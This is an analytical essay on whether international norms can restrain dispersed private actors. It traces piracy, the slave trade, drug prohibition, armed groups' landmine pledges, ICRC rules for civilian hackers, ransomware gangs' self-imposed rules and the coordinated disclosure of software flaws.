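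Nadelmann gives two main reasons why governments build international bans on private conduct. The first is that one country's police, or even two countries working together, cannot handle crimes that cross borders. The second is moral and emotional, and includes humanitarian feeling and conscience as well as fear, prejudice and the urge to convert other people.

*Nadelman* (2008), a reader's summary of the article, quotes its description of how these regimes develop in stages. In the first, most societies accept the activity under some conditions, and states are often its main practitioners. In the second, legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners redefine the activity as an evil, and governments find it harder to defend their own involvement. In the third, campaigners press all states to criminalize the activity and agree on conventions against it. If they succeed, a fourth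 stage follows, with criminal laws and police action across much of the world. Only some regimes reach the fifth stage, in which the activity survives "only on a small scale and in obscure locations".

Finnemore and Sikkink trace a norm's development until people stop arguing about it, while Nadelmann traces it until conduct changes. Agreement among states does not guarantee that change. Commitment and money help a ban succeed, but success also depends on how easily the ban can be enforced, which new technology can change.

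This claim would be circular if the only evidence that an activity was vulnerable were its decline. It can explain why some bans succeeded and others failed only if the two groups differed in ways an observer could have noticed beforehand, such as the size of the equipment.

### Pirates and slave ships

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, governments licensed private captains to rob enemy ships, and colonial merchants bought stolen cargo from unlicensed captains. Britain turned against piracy as its Atlantic trade grew. It sent warships, pardoned pirates who surrendered and hanged several hundred others. Historians estimate that roughly 2,000 pirates were active in the Atlantic around 1720 and fewer than 200 by 1726. In 1856 the leading European powers agreed to stop licensing private raiders.

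A pirate crew needed a ship, a harbour where they could repair it, and somebody on land to buy the cargo. Governments could find the harbours and buyers without knowing who the pirates were.

Pirates based in Somalia made 237 attacks in 2011 and only 15 in 2013, by the International Maritime Bureau's count. More shipowners had hired armed guards and navies were patrolling the area, which probably explains the drop better than any change in the pirates' attitude to robbery. The norm against piracy mattered among governments, because none of them protected the pirates, and even rivals such as China and the NATO countries sent warships to the same waters. Hijackings resumed in late 2023, when navies were busy with attacks on shipping in the Red Sea.

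The slave trade took much longer to end. Britain outlawed its own in 1807, and the United States banned the import of captives from 1808. Historians estimate that slave ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa, about three million of them after 1807. British patrols seized some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, or about 5% of those taken after 1807.

Many slavers escaped the patrols by sailing under the flag of a country that had not agreed to let the British search its ships. A slave ship with no captives on board could also pass for an ordinary merchant vessel. Later treaties therefore allowed the navy to seize ships fitted out for slaving, for example with shackles or far more water casks than a crew would need. This improved distinguishability, a lack of which later caused much trouble in arms control.

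Closing the markets for enslaved people reduced the Atlantic slave trade faster than intercepting slave ships did. In 1850 British warships entered the ports of Brazil, the largest buyer, to seize slave ships, and Brazil's government began to enforce its own ban. The number of captives arriving in Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to under 1,000 in 1852. Cuba kept importing captives until the 1860s, and the Atlantic trade ended when that market also closed.

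Moral conviction was essential to ending the slave trade, but it came mostly from people outside the trade. Abolitionists persuaded the British public and Parliament, and Britain then pressed other governments with payments, treaties and gunboats. Traders lost their ships and customers whatever they thought of slavery. Forced labour that needs neither an ocean-going ship nor an open market has lasted longer, and still occurs in private houses and on fishing boats.

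### Why drugs turned out differently

The drug regime has reached Nadelmann's fourth stage and stayed there. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter write in *Change is Possible* that it has concentrated almost entirely on supply since it began, though until 1961 its main principle was to regulate the trade rather than prohibit it.

An estimated 331 million people used an illegal drug in 2024, 34 per cent more than in 2014, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *List of findings*. Part of the increase reflects population growth, but the share of people who use drugs also rose by 20 per cent. It is now 6.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Cocaine production reached a record 3,708 tons in 2023, according to ReliefWeb.

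These figures do not prove that prohibition has no effect, since nobody can observe how many people would use drugs if shops sold them freely. The total harm from drugs depends largely on how many people use them, so a ban that deters some users may still do good. But prohibition has plainly not confined drug use to obscure places.

Police catch few drug users each year. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 5.9 million people came into formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two thirds of them for use or possession. Those roughly 3.9 million people were 1.2 per cent of the world's 331 million users. At that rate, a user who weighed only the benefits of drug use against the risk of punishment would be deterred only if the penalty were more than eighty times as bad as a year's drug use was good. Courts convicted about 2.2 million people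 that year for drug offences of every kind.

World opium production in 2025 was 2,100 tons, more than 70 per cent below its 2022 level, mainly because the Taliban banned opium poppies in Afghanistan in April 2022. Poppy fields are large, fixed in place and visible on satellite images, and the farmers live under a government that can destroy the crop. So the same international regime has coincided with a steep fall where the activity is easy to find. However, the share of people using opiates has barely changed, from 0.61 per cent in 2020 to 0.57 per cent in 2024. Traders' stocks may have softened the effect on use so far.

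By contrast, bans have not stopped new synthetic drugs from appearing. A chemist can alter a banned molecule and make the new one in a small laboratory. In 2024 there were 755 new psychoactive substances on the market, 118 of them identified for the first time. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) concludes that illegal markets keep evolving in response to police pressure. IDPC campaigns against punitive drug laws, but UNODC, which helps run the system IDPC criticises, also attributes the new substances to innovation by traffickers.

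Weak agreement among states cannot explain why drug prohibition has fared worse than the bans on piracy and the slave trade, because it has far wider support from governments than the campaign against the slave trade had in 1807. Victims' ability to go to the police can explain the difference only partly. Shipowners report pirates, while drug buyers and sellers both want to avoid attention, but the slave trade ended even though captives in a ship's hold could not report it.

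Size and dependence on known places better explain why the slave trade was easier to suppress than the drug trade. A slaver had to cross an ocean with hundreds of captives and sell them to planters whose estates anyone could find, whereas a drug dealer can carry a week's stock in a pocket and sell it in a private flat. Demand matters too, because an arrested dealer's customers can buy from the next one. Planters still wanted labour after the slave trade closed, but a replacement slaver would have needed another ship and a port willing to receive it.

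Intrusion software is even easier to hide than drugs, and much easier to replace. Seizing a kilogram of cocaine takes it off the market, but seizing a computer doesn't remove other copies of the program on it. In one respect hacking is closer to piracy than to the drug trade, since a company that has lost its data has good reason to complain.

### Armed groups that give up landmines

Rebel movements and militias resemble today's private holders of weapons more closely than slave traders did. They can make mines cheaply from ordinary explosives, and they cannot join the Ottawa Convention, which is open only to states and which five states have recently left. Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, cite counts of mine use by armed groups in at least 28 countries between 1999 and 2009, compared with 21 governments alleged to have used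 mines. They add that such groups may not feel bound by rules they neither helped make nor accepted.

Since 2000, Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that grew out of the campaign against landmines, has offered armed groups a substitute for joining the Ottawa Convention. A group's leaders sign a Deed of Commitment, accepting the same prohibitions as the convention's members. They also promise to destroy any mines they have and to enforce the ban with orders, training and discipline. Under Geneva Call's *Deed of Commitment* (2023), signing does not change a group's legal status, and the only penalty for a breach is that Geneva Call may publicise it.

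The signatories are political organisations with leaders, and some govern territory. They include the authorities of Puntland in Somalia, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, and the Sudanese rebels who later governed South Sudan. Bongard and Somer counted 41 by February 2012, of which 19 were no longer active armed groups. By the end of 2014 there were 50, in ten countries.

Geneva Call checks compliance by collecting reports from the signatories, comparing them with information from journalists, aid organisations and governments, and visiting the areas concerned. By 2012, 38 of the 41 signatories had reported, and Geneva Call had visited 29. No signatory had refused a visit, though governments had blocked access to five. In this respect the system was stronger than the treaty for states, whose members had never sent a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, despite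 credible allegations.

In 2006 a United Nations monitoring group reported that Puntland had received 180 anti-personnel mines from Ethiopia. Puntland and Ethiopia both denied it. Puntland's commanders let Geneva Call inspect several military stores the following year, and the inspectors found only 48 mines, which Puntland had already declared. A British demining organisation later destroyed those and helped destroy 460 more. Bongard and Somer accept that it is very hard to know whether a group has declared everything it holds.

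Attribution was the difficulty in the Philippines. In 2008, during heavy fighting, government sources accused the Moro Islamic Liberation Front of laying mines. Geneva Call's investigators could not reach the area until November 2009. They had to establish whether anyone had used mines, whether the Front was responsible, and whether its commanders knew or should have known. They confirmed mine use in two incidents and thought it probable in a third. Forces associated with the Front had probably been involved in one incident, but several armed groups had been active in the area, and the evidence was not good enough to hold the Front responsible. Investigators could not settle the question even with a named suspect, cooperative leaders and eventual access to the area.

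Bongard and Somer, who both worked for Geneva Call, describe the record as good. Signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines, and Geneva Call had found conclusive evidence of a violation in no more than one case. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed its last 2,485 stockpiled mines in 2019, according to Geneva Call. The destruction of stockpiles is the strongest part of the evidence, because those mines can no longer injure anyone. The low number of proven violations is weaker evidence because violations are hard to prove.

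Some groups may also have promised only what they were doing already. The Sudanese rebels had stopped using mines before they signed. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, tried to allow for this with yearly data on conflicts up to 2009. In a simple comparison, signatories used mines about as often as other groups. But Geneva Call tends to approach groups that use mines, so signatories may have been heavier users to begin with. When the study estimated the decision to sign and the use of mines together, signing was associated with significantly less use. Among governments, however, the Ottawa Convention seemed to restrain its members only until the model accounted for the greater likelihood that states not using mines would join.

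The finding about armed groups is encouraging, but it depends on the statistical model. The data also count bombs set off by remote control, which the deed allows.

Restraint by armed groups that signed a pledge against mines has not stopped other groups from using them, and many of the heaviest users have never signed. Geneva Call began trying to persuade the Colombian guerrilla movement FARC in 2006 but failed. In 2010–11 researchers confirmed mine use by armed groups in only four countries, the fewest since counting began in 1999. In 2024 and the first half of 2025 they found it in at least 13, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Ten of those countries had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, including Mali, Nigeria and Colombia, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) attributes 2,077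 casualties in 2024 to improvised mines, more than to any other type.

### Commanders and outside influence

The deed relies on leaders to make their fighters obey. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had long relied on them in the same way, but by 2018 it was dealing with many groups that had no clear chain of command. By October 2011, 236 armed groups had registered in the Libyan city of Misrata alone, and observers counted more than 1,000 in Syria in 2014.

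Terry and McQuinn, in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, report two years of research for the ICRC on eight armed forces and groups, from the Australian army to groups embedded in local communities. In those with a central command, restraint increased when the laws of war were part of doctrine, training and discipline. Fighters also responded better to the law combined with the values behind it than to the law alone. A 2004 ICRC study had recommended presenting the rules as law rather than morality, because people's values shifted with their reasons for fighting. The later research suggests that rules last longer when fighters make the values their own, which Hurd calls legitimacy.

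In loosely organised groups, a commander's order may never reach most of the fighters. The ICRC summary *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) argues that these groups are nevertheless not simply chaotic. Their members still listen to someone, but in looser groups that person is more likely to be an outsider. Authorities from the local to the global level compete for influence over the violence, and their influence changes with events.

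An aid worker who wants to encourage restraint therefore has to find out whom the fighters listen to, and check again later. Terry and McQuinn warn that governments obstruct this work by criminalizing contact with armed groups. The pair's eight cases show where influence can come from, but are too few to show how often that influence prevents atrocities.

### How much applies to an unknown individual

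Geneva Call can work with an armed group because the group wants recognition and has leaders who can commit its members. Signing the deed gives the group no legal status, but the ceremony in Geneva is a public sign that others take its promises seriously, and a later accusation of cheating would damage that standing. An anonymous individual cannot make promises for anyone else and has no public standing to lose. Some hacker groups are more like armed groups than lone attackers, because they have lasting names and have made pledges of their own.

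Territory is less clearly an advantage. Gleditsch and colleagues found that larger groups were more likely to sign, but that groups controlling territory were less likely to, probably because mines help to defend it. Inspectors still need a place to visit, though, so they cannot check on a person whose location nobody knows.

The loosely organised groups that the ICRC describes are more like the lone actor, since in both cases no commander can enforce the rule. But the fighters in these groups live and fight among people who know about their actions. Someone who writes malicious code at home may have family and friends who could influence them but don't know about the code.

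Aircraft hijacking, another of Nadelmann's examples, gives the sceptic's opponents more support. A hijacker may be a stranger acting alone with a cheap weapon, but has to board at an airport, where staff can search every passenger without knowing who is dangerous. Governments can identify the airport's owner and hold it to a standard, as they could with the owners of the harbours that pirates used. An international norm can therefore work even against anonymous actors, by leading states to stop sheltering an activity and to police the places and suppliers it depends on. It will achieve little against an activity that doesn't depend on particular places or suppliers, such as using a program that people have already copied.

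Even then, the precedent is reassuring only about cumulative harm, since pirates still made 15 attacks off Somalia in 2013.

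## Rules for hackers

Hacking is the most direct test of the sceptic's argument. A hacker needs only a network connection, can use a false name, and does not depend on a harbour, poppy field or airport that a government could watch. Diplomats, the Red Cross, criminal gangs and security researchers have all written rules for hacking, with very different results.

### Eleven norms for governments

Experts from twenty states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms in the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Three are mainly prohibitions. A government should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. It should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law, or knowingly support others who do. It should not interfere with other countries' emergency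 response teams, the specialists who deal with computer attacks, or use its own teams to attack anybody.

Under the other eight, governments should cooperate to make networks more secure, weigh all the evidence before reacting to an incident, help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should protect their own critical infrastructure and respond when another country asks for help with an attack on its infrastructure. They should also keep the supply of technology trustworthy, try to stop malicious tools from spreading, and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

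All eleven norms apply to states. Private hackers appear in them only as people a government should stop or prosecute, so even a government that complied perfectly would restrain hackers only as far as its police and courts could reach them.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms for governments in December 2015, the same month that Russia, which had helped to write them, attacked Ukraine's power grid and left roughly 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. The political scientist Joseph Nye recounts this in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), but thinks sceptics draw the wrong lesson from it. He argues that norms take decades to grow, and that even a norm that governments violate lets others hold the violator to account and recruit allies for a response. He points out that two decades passed between Hiroshima and the main nuclear treaties. The comparison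 offers more hope of restraining governments, which can accuse one another by name, than of restraining private hackers.

In July 2025, after four years of work, UN members agreed to set up a permanent body to discuss cybersecurity, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*. The body, called the Global Mechanism, is the first permanent forum of its kind since UN talks began in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. It held its first full session in July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that several delegations called ransomware the most acute threat. Others complained that state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and some warned that AI lets less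 skilled people carry out attacks.

Two working groups of the Global Mechanism are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Companies, charities and universities can apply to attend the main sessions, but any state can object. Only states negotiate and decide, under the terms published by the UN disarmament office, UNODA. Russia wants legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns for human rights online, warns that requiring consensus could paralyse the new body, as it hindered the previous one.

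A treaty on cybercrime would reach private people more directly, since it deals with national criminal laws, police powers and sharing electronic evidence across borders. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it as of 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it, of the forty needed for it to take effect. The United States has not signed. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, intends to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. An older convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, already serves a similar purpose among some eighty countries, but neither Russia nor China has joined it.

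Some governments want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention before anyone has tried it out. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, and a broader Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and statements about history. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap in existing law first. Most governments accept the treaty's core, which covers crimes such as breaking into a hospital's computers, but they disagree about what else counts as cybercrime, and that dispute could slow the treaty.

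### The Red Cross addresses the hackers themselves

On 4 October 2023 two advisers at the ICRC published eight rules for civilians who carry out cyber operations in a war. In shortened form, the ICRC rules are:

1. Do not attack civilian objects, such as companies, public services and private property.
2. Do not use tools that spread by themselves and damage military and civilian systems alike.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians, and stop if the harm to them risks being excessive.
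4. Do not carry out any operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things that people need to survive, such as drinking water, or that could release dangerous forces, such as dams and nuclear power stations.
6. Do not threaten violence in order to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not incite or help others to break the laws of war.
8. Follow these rules even if the enemy does not.

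The eighth rule rejects reciprocity, the main support for wartime restraint between states in Morrow's study.

The ICRC also reminded governments of four obligations. A state is responsible for what hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It must not encourage civilians to break the laws of war. It must take feasible steps to prevent violations by hackers on its territory, as part of its general duty of due diligence. It must also prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations.

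Rodenhäuser (2026), one of the two advisers, describes the rules in *Civilian hackers in war* as a plain-language selection from existing law, though news reports called them new rules of engagement. He gives several reasons why that law binds private people as well as armies. Many of its prohibitions do not specify who must obey them. The Geneva Conventions require states to punish anyone who commits a grave breach, soldier or not. After the Second World War, an American tribunal convicted German industrialists, who were private citizens, of war crimes, and held that the laws of war bound private individuals no less than officials. Breaking most of the eight rules can therefore be a war crime.

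The rules apply only to acts connected with an armed conflict, so a gang that extorts money from a hospital purely for profit breaks criminal law but not the laws of war. The first three rules apply only to "attacks", which the ICRC defines as operations that could reasonably be expected to damage, disable or destroy objects, or to injure or kill people. Volunteer hackers mostly use unsophisticated methods to briefly disrupt websites and online services, and lawyers can argue about whether that counts as disabling them. Rodenhäuser adds that operations against civilian targets are not automatically lawful just because they fall below this threshold.

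### Refusals on Wednesday, pledges by Friday

Press accounts of the hackers' response contradict one another, largely because two of the best-known groups changed or settled their position within days.

Killnet was a pro-Russian group whose leader used the name Killmilk. The IT Army of Ukraine began when a Ukrainian minister publicly called for volunteers two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022. According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the IT Army distributed targets and tools to volunteers through the messaging service Telegram, where it soon had about 300,000 subscribers. The paper also describes an in-house team with likely links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence services.

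The BBC's *Rules of engagement issued to hacktivists after chaos* (Tidy, 3 October 2023) carried the first reactions and reported that some groups planned to ignore the rules. Killnet and Anonymous Sudan were among them, according to The Record's *‘War has no rules’*. The IT Army's spokesman said it had yet to decide and complained that keeping the rules could put one side at a disadvantage, according to Computing's *Red Cross publishes hacktivist rules of engagement*.

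Other groups openly scorned the rules. On the day the ICRC published them, the pro-Ukrainian group Hdr0 replaced the front page of the Russian Red Cross's website with its own message and declared that "there are no rules in war". The spokesman of another Ukrainian group told The Record that hacking was among the most humane ways to strike an enemy's infrastructure, and that the Red Cross should worry about Russian killings and torture instead.

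By 6 October the two largest groups had come to accept the rules. Killmilk announced on Telegram that Killnet would comply, and told the BBC that he agreed to the rules as a "first step from Killnet to peace". BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict* reports that the IT Army promised to "make best efforts to follow the rules". Groups working for other causes still told the BBC that they would not follow them.

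Accounts of the hackers' response therefore differ by source, with those that rely on the first BBC article describing a general refusal and those that rely on the second describing a breakthrough. Both descriptions are accurate for the days they cover. SecurityWeek's *Red Cross Publishes Rules of Engagement for Hacktivists During War*, which relies on the first article, even lists the IT Army, which was undecided, among the groups unlikely to comply. Relying on the second, a member of an ICRC advisory board wrote in The Conversation (2023) that "something extraordinary" had happened.

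### What the hackers did next

Killnet's pledge did not last long, judging by the group's own claims. On 8 October, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, it claimed to have taken an Israeli government website offline. In December it claimed responsibility for an attack that cut off Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator with about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service blamed a Russian military intelligence unit, so Killnet's claim was probably false. But a group that took the first rule seriously would be unlikely to want credit for cutting off millions of civilians.

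The IT Army's record is harder to judge. Three weeks after its promise, it claimed an attack on internet providers in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Russian forces probably used those providers, which could make them a lawful target. Even then, the third rule would have required the attackers to limit the effects on residents. In March 2024 the group told reporters that it kept to certain "red lines", according to The Star's *Ukraine ‘hacktivists’ fighting Russia on digital front* (2024). It had already told the BBC that it had long ruled out healthcare targets, so if it did spare hospitals, the ICRC may have had little influence on that decision.

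Later reviews are discouraging. In the Lieber Institute's *One Year On* (2025), the legal scholar Samuel White finds that compliance "remains elusive" and that reposting the rules is not the same as internalising them. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *From hackers to tech companies*, write that civilian hacker groups still often target banks, pharmacies, hospitals and other civilian services. Neither review counts attacks or compares the two groups' attacks before and after October 2023.

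Even if attacks had clearly fallen, it would have been hard to credit the pledges. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) measured the activity of low-level hackers after the invasion and found a significant but short-lived burst. Many defaced websites mostly for fun and soon lost interest. A norm that seems to restrain such people may have been adopted only after they had moved on.

The leaders also promised more than they could deliver. Geneva Call could ask a rebel commander to collect and destroy mines, whereas Killmilk had 90,000 Telegram followers and the IT Army had 160,000. Most of these followers had never met the people issuing the targets. The leaders could control only the list of targets and the tools they handed out. A promise limited to those would have been easier for outsiders to check.

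Governments could have done more than the groups' leaders, but they had reasons not to. Ukrainian officials praised their volunteers and encouraged others to join while pressing for courts to treat Russian cyberattacks as war crimes, according to The Record's *Red Cross releases ethical guidelines for hacktivists in war*. Some other states have asked their citizens to stay out of such operations.

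### Gangs that promise to spare hospitals

Criminals have their own rules. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or steal its data, then demand money. In many gangs, a core group supplies the software and the brand, and affiliates carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, journalists at BleepingComputer asked several ransomware gangs whether they would keep attacking medical organisations. Two, Maze and DoppelPaymer, said they would not. Within days, Maze published records from a London company that tests medicines, which it had attacked shortly before making the promise. That September, attackers using DoppelPaymer's software disabled computer systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently while aiming at the university. The attackers handed over the key to unlock the files after police told them they had hit a hospital.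 A woman died after her ambulance had to go to another city, though prosecutors could not show that the delay killed her.

Other gangs also showed only partial restraint. Conti gave Ireland's health service a free decryption key in May 2021 but kept threatening to publish patients' data. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, LockBit apologised, provided a key and said it had expelled the affiliate. Its rules had banned affiliates from encrypting files where this could cause deaths, but allowed them to steal medical data.

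Such gestures suggest the gangs saw hospitals as different from other victims. They may also have feared the police attention a death would bring. In either case, the decryption key arrived after the damage was done, and staff in Ireland needed months to restore their systems.

The number of reported attacks did not fall overall. The FBI's complaint centre received 148 reports of ransomware from American healthcare organisations in 2021, 210 in 2022, 249 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. From 2021 to 2023, healthcare reported more attacks than any other part of critical infrastructure. These figures are a rough guide, because many victims never complain to the FBI and changes in reporting may explain some of the rise. They are enough to show that hospitals did not become safe, but they cannot show how many attacks the gangs' rules prevented.

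In December 2023 the FBI seized the websites of the gang ALPHV and gave hundreds of its victims the means to unlock their files. ALPHV's administrator retaliated by lifting nearly all restrictions on affiliates, including the one protecting hospitals. Two months later, American agencies reported that healthcare had since become the most common sector among the nearly seventy victims ALPHV had named. One victim was Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Its parent company paid about 22 million dollars, and the breach exposed data on roughly 190 million people. The gang then disappeared with the money, reportedly without paying the affiliate who carried out the attack. A gang can discard its name, along with its rules, as easily as people can discard the online pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick studied.

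A single attack can lead to someone's death. In June 2024 ransomware disabled a company that analysed blood for several large London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, had contributed to a patient's death.

### Gangs that do spare Russia

Many of the same gangs follow another rule much more faithfully. Russian-speaking groups commonly forbid their affiliates to attack organisations in Russia and neighbouring former Soviet states, and some have built the exclusion into their software. The gangs' public lists of victims contain thousands of American and European organisations and very few Russian ones.

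The usual explanation is an unspoken bargain in which the authorities leave the criminals alone as long as the victims are abroad. The Russian government has shown it can find them when it wants to. In January 2022, during a brief period of cooperation with Washington, the Russian security service arrested fourteen suspected members of the gang REvil and released video of the raids. Cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

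The same kinds of hackers, using the same tools, thus made similar promises to hospitals and Russian companies. A gang that attacks an American hospital risks indictment in a country its members can avoid visiting, while one that attacks a Russian bank risks arrest by police who may already know where its members live. This is strong evidence that enforcement by the government where a hacker lives is more effective than a rule that relies on self-restraint.

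The comparison is imperfect because the two rules also differ in how much income a gang gives up by following them. A gang that spares Russia loses little, since the rest of the world is available and richer, while hospitals are tempting victims because they cannot stop working. Patriotism may play a part too, but enforcement explains some exceptions better. A Russian-speaking gang called OldGremlin has attacked Russian companies for years, so a shared language and nationality do not stop everybody. Hackers who support Ukraine have had no reason to fear their own police for attacking Russian targets.

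The contrast also corrects the sceptic's third premise, about anonymity. Members of these gangs may be unknown to American detectives but well known to Russian ones, and their government does not want to stop them from attacking foreigners. The UN norm against knowingly tolerating such attacks addresses this problem, but the attacks continued after Russia accepted the norm.

### Researchers who report what they find

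Finding a flaw in somebody else's software takes many of the same skills as breaking into a computer. A person who finds a flaw can use it, sell it, publish it or tell the software's maker. In the 1990s, people had not settled on which of these was right. Companies often ignored reports or threatened the people who sent them, and some researchers published every detail at once to force companies to fix the flaws.

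Coordinated disclosure has since become normal. The finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. In 2000, somebody known publicly only by the pseudonym rain forest puppy published an early version of this policy, which set out how quickly a maker should reply and when the finder could go public. A response centre at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a standard delay of 45 days before publication, and Google's research team Project Zero later chose 90.

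Because of the deadline, this expectation rests on reciprocity as well as good will. The researcher keeps quiet about the flaw as long as the company works on a repair, and the company knows that publication will embarrass it if it does nothing. Each side can punish the other, even if they have never met and one of them uses a false name.

Reputation gives researchers another reason to comply. Companies publicly credit researchers who find flaws, and a long list of credits leads to invitations, contracts and jobs. Platforms such as HackerOne, which pass reports from researchers to companies, keep a record of accepted reports under each researcher's handle. A researcher who broke the rules would lose the standing built under that handle. The platform usually needs the researcher's real details to pay them, while other users may see only the handle. This arrangement resembles the certified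 pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick recommended.

Companies also pay hackers to report security flaws. The browser company Netscape began doing so in 1995. Google paid nearly 12 million dollars to more than 600 researchers in 2024, and HackerOne's clients paid 81 million dollars in the year to mid-2025. Payment cannot fully explain why hackers report flaws, because the Pentagon's standing programme offers none and had still received more than 50,000 reports by 2024.

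Legal protection for people who report flaws came last, and removed a penalty they had faced for doing the right thing. In 2016 the Pentagon invited hackers to test some of its public websites; more than 1,400 registered, and they found 138 valid flaws. In 2020 the American government ordered its civilian agencies to publish policies for accepting reports and to promise not to take legal action against people who followed them in good faith. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, and Belgium wrote a similar protection into law in 2023. The UN norm on responsible reporting, the tenth of eleven, fits this pattern because governments can encourage the practice without knowing who the researchers are.

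Reporting security flaws to vendors is the best example so far of a norm spreading among dispersed and often pseudonymous people. Those who adopted it wanted recognition, at least under a handle, and it gave them an attractive alternative to misuse. It appeals much less to people who want to do harm or who can find a buyer that pays more. Brokers who supply governments have advertised payments of several million dollars for the most valuable flaws in phones. Google counted 75 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited in 2024, and nobody knows how many other flaws people found and kept secret.

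A government can also use the reporting of flaws for its own purposes. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and critics suspect that its intelligence services exploit these flaws before they are fixed. A Chinese researcher who reports every flaw responsibly may therefore unintentionally add to the government's stock of weapons.

Disclosing software flaws helps even if only some hackers do it, because each repair removes one way into the computers of everyone who installs it. But a single flaw in widely used software can expose millions of machines, so even one hacker who doesn't report a flaw may matter a great deal.

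### How often investigators find the attacker

In 2018 the American think tank Third Way estimated that about three in every thousand reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. At that rate, a selfish person considering a single attack would be deterred only by a penalty more than 300 times as large as the profit. The estimate is old and rough, and it combines petty fraud with attacks on pipelines, which receive far more police attention.

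It also describes incidents rather than people. If each attack carried an independent 0.3 per cent chance of arrest, somebody who carried out 200 attacks would have a 45 per cent chance of being arrested at some point (1 − 0.997^200). The police are therefore more likely to catch career extortionists than a person who plans to attack once.

Investigators often identify attackers they cannot arrest. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two police officers and eight employees of a private hacking company. None of the twelve was in custody. In January 2026 German and Ukrainian investigators publicly named a Russian as the suspected leader of the ransomware gang Black Basta, and Germany began an international search for him. Such suspects are no longer anonymous, but they can remain safe from arrest as long as they stay in their home countries.

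Hackers who travel, or who live in countries that cooperate, risk arrest. In February 2025 police in Thailand arrested four Russians suspected of belonging to a ransomware gang. The next month Israel extradited to the United States a man accused of writing software for LockBit. In July British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20, less than three months after attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. In 2026 Interpol announced 1,462 arrests in a crackdown on cybercrime in Africa, which Anjum and Abdalla mention in discussing online scams and extortion. Such totals can include many people accused of fraud who never broke into a computer.

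Besides technical traces, investigators can use intercepted conversations and leaked documents, which The Record describes as the easiest way to find the people behind an attack. Ukraine identified eight members of a Russian group in 2021 by listening to their calls, though this is uncommon. Colleagues can also expose one another. After Conti declared its support for the invasion of Ukraine, somebody with access to its internal messages published tens of thousands of them. A Russian news site published what it said was Killmilk's real identity less than two months after his pledge to the Red Cross.

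Identifying hackers can also reveal that a state was behind a supposedly private group. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against a Ukrainian woman accused of helping two pro-Russian groups. She pleaded not guilty. The prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and financed one of the groups, and that employees of an organisation set up by the Russian state had created the other, NoName057(16). If the prosecutors are right, some of the hackers whom the ICRC addressed as civilians were backed by a government that could have ordered them to stop.

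European and American police had already acted against NoName057(16) in July 2025. They disrupted more than a hundred servers, arrested one person in France and another in Spain, and obtained arrest warrants for suspected organisers in Russia. They also warned more than a thousand of the group's supporters on Telegram that they could be held criminally liable. This gave volunteers who had believed nobody was watching a reason to reconsider, at least in countries where the police might follow up. The organisers in Russia remained out of reach, and the group was claiming new attacks within days.

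## Drones, autonomous weapons and printed guns

A hacker can copy a weapon at home, but someone who wants to attack with a drone or a gun has to buy, make or smuggle both the device and its payload or ammunition. A shopkeeper, customs officer or neighbour may notice, so norms addressed to governments and suppliers should have a better chance of restraining these weapons than software, even when nobody knows who the users are.

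### From a few air forces to hundreds of armed groups

In the 2000s only a few states, led by the United States and Israel, used armed drones in combat. China, Turkey and Iran began to export them in the 2010s, and Iran also supplied allied armed groups. Other groups armed shop-bought drones without a government's help. Islamic State attached explosives to them in Iraq and Syria in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican drug cartels later did the same.

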